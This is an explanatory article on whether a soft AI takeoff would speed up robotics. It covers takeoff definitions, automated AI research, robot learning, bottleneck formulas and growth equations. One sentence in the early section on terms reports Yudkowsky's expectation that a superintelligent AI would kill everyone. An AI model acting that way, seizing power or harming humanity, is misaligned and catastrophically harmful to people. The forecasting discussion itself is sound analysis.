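# Would a soft takeoff in AI speed up robotics?

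## What soft takeoff means and what counts as progress in robotics

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A soft takeoff takes years, and people can see each stage before the next one arrives. A hard takeoff takes days, weeks or a few months. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research within years, and expect robotics to speed up as a result. Whether a soft takeoff would speed up robotics depends a good deal on what counts as progress, since better software for existing robots, better robots and more robots come about in different ways.

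### Where the terms come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. On that scale a soft takeoff of five years counts as moderate. Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as the effort going into the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expected the effort to climb steeply after "crossover", the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

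In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts lists this definition alongside Bostrom's scale. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would therefore be the fastest boom in history. It counts as slow because weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world by the time the strongest ones appeared.

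Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of hard takeoff, rejected the test. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. This was partly because he thought regulation and reluctance kept half-capable systems out of the economy, which would make output figures a poor measure of how capable AI had become.

The terms for AI takeoff have confused even people who use them daily. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that "slow" makes readers expect a longer wait, although a smooth takeoff may finish at an earlier date because developers start using weaker AI to develop AI sooner. Raemon preferred "soft" and "hard", or "smooth" and "sharp". *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French safety centre CeSIA, separates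 speed from continuity, because progress can be very quick without any sudden jump and a slow takeoff can still contain surprises.

The choice of starting line also changes the forecasts. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measured takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them, and put the chance of that taking under three years at about 50%. When he counted from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, the chance fell to about 30%. His beliefs about AI were the same in both cases. (Both figures assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100.)

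### What it means to automate AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research roughly into scientists' tasks and engineers' tasks. Scientists' tasks include proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, making sense of odd results and deciding which ideas get computing time. Engineers' tasks include writing the code for experiments, watching for crashes and fixing them. Under partial automation, AI does some of these tasks and people do the rest. Under full automation, AI drives the whole process. The report uses "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up the work, and a company that says it has automated research may mean no more than that. In the strict sense, "automated research" is research in which AI systems choose, run and interpret the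 experiments, while people set goals at most.

The gap between partial and full automation is large. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, distinguished them with two milestones. A "superhuman coder" does the coding work of the best human engineer, faster and in many copies, but people still pick the experiments. A "superhuman AI researcher" also picks the experiments. The forecasters guessed that the coder would make coding about 100 times faster but progress in AI software only about 5 times faster, because researchers would still wait for experiments to run and argue about what to try next. They guessed that the superhuman AI researcher would make progress 25 times faster. They say these estimates rest on judgement.

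By mid-2026 the leading laboratories were well into the partial stage. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose the problems. Anthropic also describes a trial that comes close to the strict sense, in which a team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety question of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves and using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

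### How a robot works, and how it learns

A robot arm is a chain of stiff links connected by joints. A motor turns each joint, and a sensor called an encoder measures its angle. One or more cameras film the workspace, and some robot hands have sensors that register contact or force. A program or neural network called the policy turns these sensor readings into commands, such as new joint angles, which the motors carry out. The movement changes the readings, and the policy runs again, many times a second. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats this continuous feedback with the physical world as the defining feature of its field.

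In the simplest case, the policy is a list of positions that an engineer typed in. This works for a welding arm as long as every car door arrives in the same place. For less predictable work, developers now train neural networks. The type that has attracted the most attention is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" directly into movements. Developers want VLAs to be capable of transfer, the ability to handle objects, places and tasks that were absent from their training.

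The most direct way to train a policy is to have it copy a person. In teleoperation, a human operator controls the robot at a distance while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands. Training then adjusts the network until, for each recorded moment, it produces roughly the command the operator gave. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this behaviour cloning. It also describes a more ambitious variant, inverse reinforcement learning, which is a method for inferring the expert's aim from the demonstrations, since an aim may carry over to new situations better than the exact motions do. With copying, developers don't have to state the goal as a number, as the paper on the open-source library *LeRobot* (2026) points out, and the robot does much less dangerous experimenting. The drawback is that a person has to operate the robot for every demonstration.

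Trial and error, or reinforcement learning, needs no demonstrator. Developers define a reward, for instance a point for every moment the cup is off the table and upright. The robot makes attempts, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. Formally, it seeks the policy π with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the discount $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many attempts. Making many attempts is difficult with a physical arm because the early ones are close to random, and random movements break cups and eventually the arm.

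That is why so much robot training happens in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes simulators that run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time. Policies trained this way have guided four-legged robots over rough ground and flown racing drones faster than human champions.

A policy that works in simulation often does worse on a physical robot, and this drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it as the difference between a policy's expected return in the two settings, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. If an arm earns one point per grasp and grasps 95 of 100 cups in simulation but 60 of 100 on a real table, the gap is 0.35 points per attempt. One cause is that a real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less force than they did in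 simulation. Real parts also wear with use. Simulators simplify how materials deform under a gripper and how friction changes with speed, because modeling both accurately takes more computing time. Training can also produce a movement that works only because of an error in the simulated physics.

Some of these mismatches are much easier to remove than others. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), developers can correct wrong joint limits or poor calibration by modelling the robot more carefully, but friction, contact and motor delays are hard to correct. That hurts grasping and assembly in particular. However, a simulator does not have to be perfect if the policy tolerates the differences. A common way to achieve this is to vary friction, weight and lighting at random during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation.

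### Better software, better bodies, more robots

Suppose a laboratory owns a robot arm that its staff know can fold shirts, because an operator does it by teleoperation. When the operator goes home, the arm stands idle because nobody has a policy that can do the job. A year later someone releases one, and the arm folds shirts all night. The laboratory still has one arm, with the same motors, joints and cameras, so all the progress was in software.

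The example also gives a rough test. If a person can do the task by controlling the robot, the body is good enough and the missing piece is the policy. Failure doesn't show that the body is inadequate, because the operator may have been held back by lag or by controls that give no sense of touch, and a good policy might still succeed with the same hardware.

Better robot bodies are another kind of progress, such as stronger or lighter motors, hands with more usable fingers, and skin that can feel an object slipping. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, told an industry panel in January 2026 that sensing and manipulation remained major challenges and that robots were far from matching the human hand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026).

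The number of robots can rise or fall while the technology hardly changes. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, up 272% on a year earlier, which implies about 5,100 in the first half of 2025. The increase shows that factories built more and customers ordered more, but each robot could be no more capable than last year's. The Irish Times' *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* (2026) recounts that the American supermarket chain Kroger announced in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses. Nothing suggests the machines had got worse. Such warehouses are profitable only at high volume, and planning one can take three years, so a wrong forecast of demand is enough to make one fail.

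### A higher level or a faster rate

Even within one kind of progress, "speeding up" can mean a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the growth rate. For example, if some measure of what robots can do is 100 today and grows by 10% a year, AI could deliver a single 50% improvement in the first year, after which growth returns to 10%. Or it could raise growth to 20% a year and keep it there.

| Year | No change (10% a year) | One-off gain of 50% in year 1 | Growth raised to 20% a year |
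|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 165 | 120 |
| 3 | 133 | 200 | 173 |
| 5 | 161 | 242 | 249 |
| 10 | 259 | 389 | 619 |

The one-off gain puts robotics a little over four years ahead of schedule, and the lead stays that size. The higher growth rate adds almost a year of extra progress every year, so it overtakes the one-off gain during year five, although it looks much less impressive in the first year. An impressive new robot model is therefore weak evidence that the field has accelerated, and it takes several years of measurements to tell a one-off gain from a higher growth rate.

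Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, uses this kind of rate to measure takeoff itself. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she asks how many "years of progress", at the pace human scientists set over the past two decades, physical technology would make in each calendar year once AI could do all of the scientists' intellectual work. Her list of physical technologies includes robotics, batteries, materials and spacecraft. In the table, the 20% case comes to about 1.9 years of progress per year. On the hard-takeoff view that Cotra sketches, physical technology barely changes while AI improves itself over some months, and then centuries of progress arrive within months, weeks or even days, so nobody could watch robotics speed up along the way or do much about it.

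In a soft takeoff, AI systems would be strong researchers for years while people still ran the laboratories and factories, and progress in robotics takes years. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told the same January panel that customers typically need two to three years to get used to working alongside robots, and that his company's humanoids, due for factory tests in 2026, would reach deployment in 2028. Toner and colleagues add that AI able to automate AI research might still need a lot of data and trial and error before it was useful in other fields, and that such a lag would give governments time to respond. Anthropic thinks robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can improve itself. If it did, a soft takeoff would be long enough for the change to show up in robots that people could test and count.

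## The argument that automated AI research would speed up robotics

Anthropic's remark that robotics "might quickly follow" self-improving AI leaves out several steps. A reply on Second Thoughts, a blog by the AI commentator Steve Newman, fills in some of them. The writer argues that robot software is already improving through the techniques that produced today's language models, and that AI able to do most knowledge work would improve it faster and might do the same for hardware. Once capable robots seemed close, the prospect of profit would attract a lot of investment. The writer admits that "this is all handwaving".

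With the steps written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. General-purpose AI then improves faster than it does now.
3. Better general-purpose AI makes robots better, either by controlling them or by doing robotics research.
4. The need for data, physical tests and better robot bodies does not cancel the gain.

If all four hold, robotics improves faster than it would have with human researchers alone. The argument is strongest for robot software. It can extend to robot bodies, since AI can also design hands and motors, but it doesn't put more robots into the world, because factories have to make them. (Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats that as a feedback loop of its own, in which robot factories build more robot factories.)

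### What could make the premises false

Some people close to the work already expect AI to take over AI research. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI would do the whole job. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026. Both men work for companies with a stake in the prediction, and they could be wrong. Newman points out in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and informally trying out models. He expects some of these jobs to resist automation longer than others, and suggests watching whether AI speeds up a steadily wider range of tasks. A large gain on the same few tasks, with people supervising as closely as before, would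 count against the premise that AI will take over AI research.

Even if AI did all the research, general-purpose AI might not improve much faster, because researchers need computing time for experiments as well as ideas. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the non-profit Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They still expected a shortage of computing power to limit progress. Such a shortage would reduce the speed-up but not eliminate it. In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), Forethought cites estimates that automation would make progress in AI software 2 to 20 times faster at first, and calls them very speculative. Automating research would fail to speed up AI progress only if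 extra thinking added almost nothing, or if new ideas became harder to find as quickly as the number of AI researchers grew.

Even if the claims about automated research are wrong, robotics would still benefit from general-purpose AI, at whatever pace human researchers could improve it. Those claims are only necessary for concluding that progress would accelerate. People can test separately, today, whether general-purpose AI improves robots.

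That link could take two forms. The first is direct control, which Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, describes in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026). Language models can already use calculators and web browsers as tools, and Isola thinks they could soon use robots in the same way. A robot with an internet connection could then become more useful on the day a better model came out, without new motors, sensors or on-board chips. Isola concedes that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than purpose-built systems and have delays between commands. He expects that direct control would spread intelligence to many more machines, and much faster than happens now.

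In the other form, AI does the work of a robotics researcher, such as writing training code, building simulators and choosing experiments. The resulting robot may run its own small policy without a language model. Either form is enough for the premise to hold. It would be false if skill with text and code helped neither with movement and contact nor with the problems that slow robotics researchers down.

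Robotics differs most from AI research on the last premise. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson responds to critics who say that AI will run short of real-world data by arguing that an AI company produces much of the data it needs itself, chiefly examples of people doing AI research. A robotics company does not, because its data come from machines or people moving objects. The premise would be false if each improvement in a policy took a fixed number of hours of robot operation, regardless of how clever the researchers were.

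The argument could also hold for robots' software but not for their bodies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their "brains" are bad. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough and that they could work for long without repairs. He recalls visiting a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

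### Little by little, or all at once

People who accept all four premises can still expect very different outcomes. In a gradual speedup, each better model helps robotics a little. One generation writes training code with fewer bugs, the next finds the fault in a simulator, and a typical project takes less time with each release.

AI might do little to speed up robotics until a model is good enough, and then speed it up a great deal at once. Amelia Michael argues for this possibility in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. She imagines robotics companies collecting teleoperation data until a frontier model can build a simulator accurate enough to replace most of it. Anyone who had extrapolated from the companies' own trend would then have underestimated how quickly robots could improve. She also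 thinks it quite possible that no model can remove the need for real data. Coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, which she sees as possible evidence for this.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* gives another reason to expect a sudden start. Companies racing to build the best AI, it argues, have little reason to automate anything but AI research, except to raise or earn money. They work on AI research constantly, so they find the easy gains there quickly. Easy gains in other fields may go unused for years, until a company with very capable models turns to them. If that is right, robotics could speed up suddenly even if the models had improved smoothly.

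Three kinds of observation would help to tell the gradual version from the threshold version:

- **Scores on a fixed set of robot tasks across many models.** Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several language models control of simulated and physical robots, with commands ranging from direct motor control to higher-level instructions. If researchers repeated a test like this on every new model, gradual improvement would appear as a slope and a threshold as a flat line followed by a jump.
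- **The amount of new robot data that a laboratory needs for each new task.** A slow decline fits the gradual version. A sudden fall soon after the release of a frontier model fits the threshold version.
- **The time that a robotics project of a standard size takes.** This is harder to measure, because laboratories seldom run the same project twice.

A pass-or-fail test can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a job has ten steps and the robot must get all of them right, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success on the whole job from about 11% to about 60%. Giving partial credit for each step would show the improvement as steady.

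The threshold version is also much harder to refute. If several new models in a row do nothing for robotics, that is evidence against the gradual version, but someone who believes in a threshold can always say that the models haven't reached it yet. To be testable, the claim needs a stated level, such as "a model that can pilot an unfamiliar arm as well as a novice teleoperator", and a prediction of what will happen within a year of a model reaching it.

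### The bottleneck formula

Speeding up one part of a project helps only as much as that part's share of the whole. If a share $p$ of the work is work that AI speeds up $s$ times, and the rest takes as long as before, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers with many processors, and programmers call it Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI agents, where the slow part is whatever is new enough to need human thought.

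A robotics project might take 100 weeks, with 60 spent on thinking and coding and 40 on physical tests. If AI does the thinking and coding 20 times faster, those 60 weeks shrink to 3, and the project takes 43 weeks, about 2.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 2.5 times faster, because the tests would still take 40 weeks. A much larger speedup would require shorter tests. If the tests also took half as long, the project would take 23 weeks, about 4.3 times faster.

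| Speed-up of thinking and coding | Tests unchanged | Tests take half the time | Tests take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.9 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 20 times | 2.3 | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Moving to the right in the table raises the overall speedup far more than moving down the first column, which adds very little. Increases in the share of the work that AI can do also matter more as that share grows. With AI 20 times faster, a share of 80% gives an overall speedup of 4.2 times, 90% gives 6.9 and 95% gives 10.3. Research could therefore seem to speed up suddenly towards the end, even if the share handed to AI rises steadily.

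The 60–40 split is an illustration, and the right figure for robotics is uncertain. *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, written by the founders of Safe Robotics for SoTA Letters, sorts the field's work by speed. It counts training as fast because it is digital. Hardware design is mostly slow, although coding agents have begun to design parts as code. Data collection, maintenance and reinforcement learning on physical robots are slow. Safe Robotics sells access to robots for testing, so its founders have an interest in calling physical work the obstacle, but their list suggests that 40% may be too low for some laboratories. Karthik Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) supposes that AI can help with only 30% of what holds commercial aviation back, which caps the speed-up at about 1.4 times. The rest is building prototypes, running thousands of hours of physical tests, convincing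 regulators and replacing fleets.

Other fields give some reason to think that physical work can be sped up a lot. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) puts plausible upper bounds on the speedup at about 100 times for thinking tasks and 25 times for physical ones. At those speeds the 100-week project would take just over two weeks, with tests still filling almost three-quarters of that time. The bounds draw on the best results from automated laboratories, for example in materials discovery and chemical synthesis, where machines run many experiments in parallel, day and night. It would be much harder to shorten a test in which a robot has to walk for a month to show that its knees last.

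One small measurement comes from robotics itself. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, improve policies on physical robots, with one agent to each robot station. Going from one station to eight cut the time to master a block-pushing task from about five hours to two, and the time to master inserting pins into 4 mm holes from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many agents and robot stations made the work about 2.5 times faster on the first task and at least 2.2 times faster on the second. With $s = 8$ in the formula, the first result implies that agents could divide up about 69% of the work, and that no number of stations would make it more than about 3.2 times faster. This extrapolation is only an indication, because it comes from two rough figures.

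The robots often stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to answer. As the fleet grew, each robot moved for a smaller share of the time, because agents spent longer summarising one another's work. The agents' thinking time was therefore still part of the bottleneck in this experiment, and faster AI would have relieved it. However, people had already helped to build systems to reset the scene and check the result, and these jobs are slow in an ordinary laboratory.

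### Can better thinking replace tests?

The main objection to the formula is that it holds the amount of testing fixed. A better researcher needs fewer tests because she picks the ones that will teach her most. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this point about AI research in a passage that Newman quotes. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time and gets no faster, the formula implies that progress can be at most twice as fast. But if the AI chooses much better experiments, each hour of work yields more, so the speedup can be larger.

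In the 100-week project, an AI that learned as much from 10 weeks of tests as people learn from 40 would finish in 13 weeks, 7.7 times as fast. It might find the faulty joint from old recordings, or try a thousand grasps in simulation and test only the best five on a physical arm. AI can also use its extra thinking to build a better simulator, so that every later test takes less time.

Newman replied that AI research involves many activities, and that great skill at one can't always make up for slowness at another. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments long before it became good at choosing them. He added that, in practice, the formula often starts to limit engineers when they try to make a system just twice as fast, so forecasts of a thousandfold speed-up depend on nearly perfect workarounds.

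The reply is stronger in robotics. An engineer who wants to know how a gripper's artificial skin holds up to a month of hard use may have to use it hard for a month. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that simulation would be an imperfect substitute. Testing 50 grippers at once gives a better average but takes just as long. Heavier loads can shorten the test, but then someone has to show that a gripper wears out in the same way under heavy loads as in normal use. Some physical tests are also needed because simulations can be wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that all three of their coding agents could solve the block-pushing task in a simulator, but only one could solve it on a physical robot.

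Tests also often have to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out that today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team. They have to find an improvement, install it, test it and start again, and each round depends on the one before. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better tools and robots might one day let them rebuild the factory much faster.

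Both sides are partly right, but about different periods. Soon after a big improvement in AI, laboratories would still have their old robots, simulators and habits, so the formula with a fixed amount of testing would be fairly accurate. Over several years they would redesign their work around plentiful AI thinking, and estimates that held testing fixed would be too low. A soft takeoff is long enough for some of this redesign.

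### Companies with the same computing power and different researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, devised a thought experiment about how much extra thinking is worth when other resources stay the same. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

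| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median for a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies today | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

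AutomatedCorp is a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp therefore speeds up progress at least tenfold, and he argues that the similar step to AutomatedCorp should do about as much. His best guess is 20 times. If computing power alone set the pace, SlowCorp would keep up with NormalCorp, which is hard to believe when SlowCorp has only 800 people and a week to work.

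The argument's weak point is the assumption that stepping up helps about as much as stepping down hurts. Greenblatt gives a counterexample: cutting a farm's water to a hundredth of the usual amount would greatly reduce its wheat harvest, but multiplying the water by a hundred would barely increase it. He doubts that AI research is like this, because computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without the field settling into one narrow range where neither input limits progress. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. In their version of the thought experiment, the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be roughly the human step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. He says people should expect gains from stepping up, as the aliens would, unless there is a special reason to think that the benefits run out exactly at human speed.

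Readers of *Slow corporations* on the forum LessWrong were less sure. One observed that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, while current methods suit the current ratio of researchers to chips. Methods adapted as computing power gradually grew, but SlowCorp would start with methods that had not adapted to its ratio. Some of its failure would therefore come from this mismatch, which is not evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

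A robotics version of the thought experiment replaces chips with robots. An ordinary company gets 1,000 robots for a year, a slow company gets 50,000 robots for a week, and an automated company gets 20 robots for 50 years, so each has about 1,000 robot-years of testing. The slow company would surely do badly, because it would have too few people to decide what 50,000 robots should try. That part of the intuition still applies, and it suggests that thinking matters in robotics as well.

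The step up to the automated company applies less well to robotics. The company's 50 years of work take place in one calendar year, and Greenblatt can treat the two periods as equivalent because a long computation on a few chips can usually be replaced by a short one on many. He tells readers to ignore any advantage that AutomatedCorp would get from running one computation for years. A robot's week-long endurance test can't be shortened that way, and to researchers who think 50 times as fast, it would feel like almost a year. His answer to the wheat example doesn't transfer easily either, because no one has tested the effect of giving a robotics laboratory ten million times as many machines.

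A second reader commented that, for a fair comparison, SlowCorp would also need 50 times as much sensor data and 50 times faster shipping of physical parts. Greenblatt replied that such things matter little to a year of AI progress. But collecting data and waiting for parts are much of the work in robotics, and the founders of Safe Robotics describe waiting two weeks for a replacement motor. The original argument applies almost unchanged to the part of robotics that takes place in simulation, where computing power is the scarce input. In the rest of robotics, speeding up the researchers' thinking further soon makes little difference. In the 100-week project, thinking and coding 50 times faster speeds up the work by a factor of 2.4, compared with 2.3 for 20 times faster. Halving the tests as well raises the factor from 2.4 to 4.7.

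## How research effort sets the rate of technological progress

The bottleneck formula covers a single project, but a field runs one project after another, and each success tends to make the next improvement harder to find. Growth economists describe this with an equation that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones, and most forecasts of what automated research would achieve start from it.

### The research equation

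Let $A$ be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip of a given size. Let $E$ be research effort, meaning all the work that people and AI put into improving the technology, adjusted for quality. Then

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=a\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

$\dot{A}$ is the improvement per year, so the left side is the technology's growth rate. That rate is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, divided by the level already reached raised to the power β. The constant $a$ only sets the units.

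The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among many people. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 3/4, doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, every doubling of the technology level halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve, and with β = 2, it cuts the rate to a quarter.

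For growth to stay steady, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. That happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology, or

$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E=r\,g_E$$

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. It is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (When λ is below 1, this holds exactly only if effort grows at a steady rate.)

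*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which makes r about 0.31. Research effort grew about 4% a year between 1930 and 2015. According to the equation, that sustains productivity growth of about 1.25% a year. Productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

### When AI does research on itself

Suppose an AI company has a fixed stock of chips and its AI systems do all the research. Let $A$ be the quality of the software, measured by how many AI researchers those chips can run. When $A$ doubles, research effort doubles too. Writing $E=cA$, where $c$ is a constant, turns the equation into

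$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=a\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the software's growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the number of AIs that the chips can run. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. With λ = 1, these two cases correspond to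 r of about 0.63 and 1.7. Real software can't improve infinitely, because r must fall to zero as it nears its physical limits.

Software progress can be fast even as it fizzles out. Eth and Davidson also consider a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but the software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that AI does all the research and that twice as much AI is worth twice as much research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions. They multiply r by how strongly research effort responds to better AI and by how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms. Progress feeds itself only if the product is above 1. Their rough calibration puts today's feedback loop below that level, though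 it is getting stronger.

They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI might become ever faster at optimising algorithms, where a program can quickly check each attempt, while the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve no faster than before. Robotics could then gain very little. Progress could also come in spurts, if AI sped up some parts of model training until the parts it couldn't help with limited the overall pace.

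### When AI does research on robots

Better AI can write better training code for a robot arm, but an arm that folds shirts well doesn't make the AI a better researcher. In the equation for robots, effort therefore comes from outside. Adding up progress over time gives

$$A(t)^{\beta}=A(0)^{\beta}+\beta a\int_{0}^{t}E(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

The level of robot technology depends on accumulated research effort, and robotics can't take off by itself, whatever the value of r. In the long run, the technology's growth rate is r times the growth rate of research effort. If the growth of AI effort keeps accelerating, progress in robotics speeds up with a lag, and if AI effort stops growing, that progress slows down again.

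Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that λ = 1 and β = 2, which gives r = 0.5. If effort in robotics has been growing 4% a year, robots improve about 2% a year. Now suppose AI multiplies that effort by ten overnight, and effort then resumes growing 4% a year. Progress is ten times faster at first, but the speedup fades because the researchers also use up ideas much faster.

| Years after the jump | Yearly growth rate of robot technology | Level compared with no jump |
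|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 15% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.2% | 3.0 |
| Long-run limit | 2% | 3.2 |

The limit is the square root of ten, because A² grows in proportion to cumulative effort. After five years, about the length of a soft takeoff, robots would be only 1.6 times better than otherwise. The gain would come sooner in a field already improving faster. If robots had been improving 10% a year before the jump, they would be about 2.6 times better than otherwise after five years.

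If research effort keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, robot technology eventually improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, compared with 2% a year when effort grows 4%. But reaching that rate would take years. Starting from 2% growth, robots would improve about 3% in the first year, 15% in the third and 40% in the fifth. Even this assumes that total effort grows by a factor of 2.5 a year from the start. If AI began by supplying only 1% of the research effort in robotics and its contribution grew at that pace, it would take five years to match the human researchers, and few people would notice much difference before then.

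*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar calculation for technology in general. It assumes that AI research effort has matched human effort and that the number of effective researchers then grows about fivefold a year. After a decade, productivity is around 50 times higher, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the normal rate. The gain is this large even though r is only about 0.31, because research effort grows so quickly.

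The gain fades because the equation assumes that ideas get harder to find. The same paper also considers an equation in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers and past discoveries don't make new ones harder. In that version, a one-off tenfold rise in effort would permanently raise the growth rate by a fixed amount. The choice between the equations matters a great deal for robotics, and a few years of data would do little to settle it.

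### Estimating r for AI software

A technology's long-run growth rate is r times the growth rate of research effort, so dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of r. Eth and Davidson do this for computer algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. That makes r about 4, though they warn that the assumptions are questionable.

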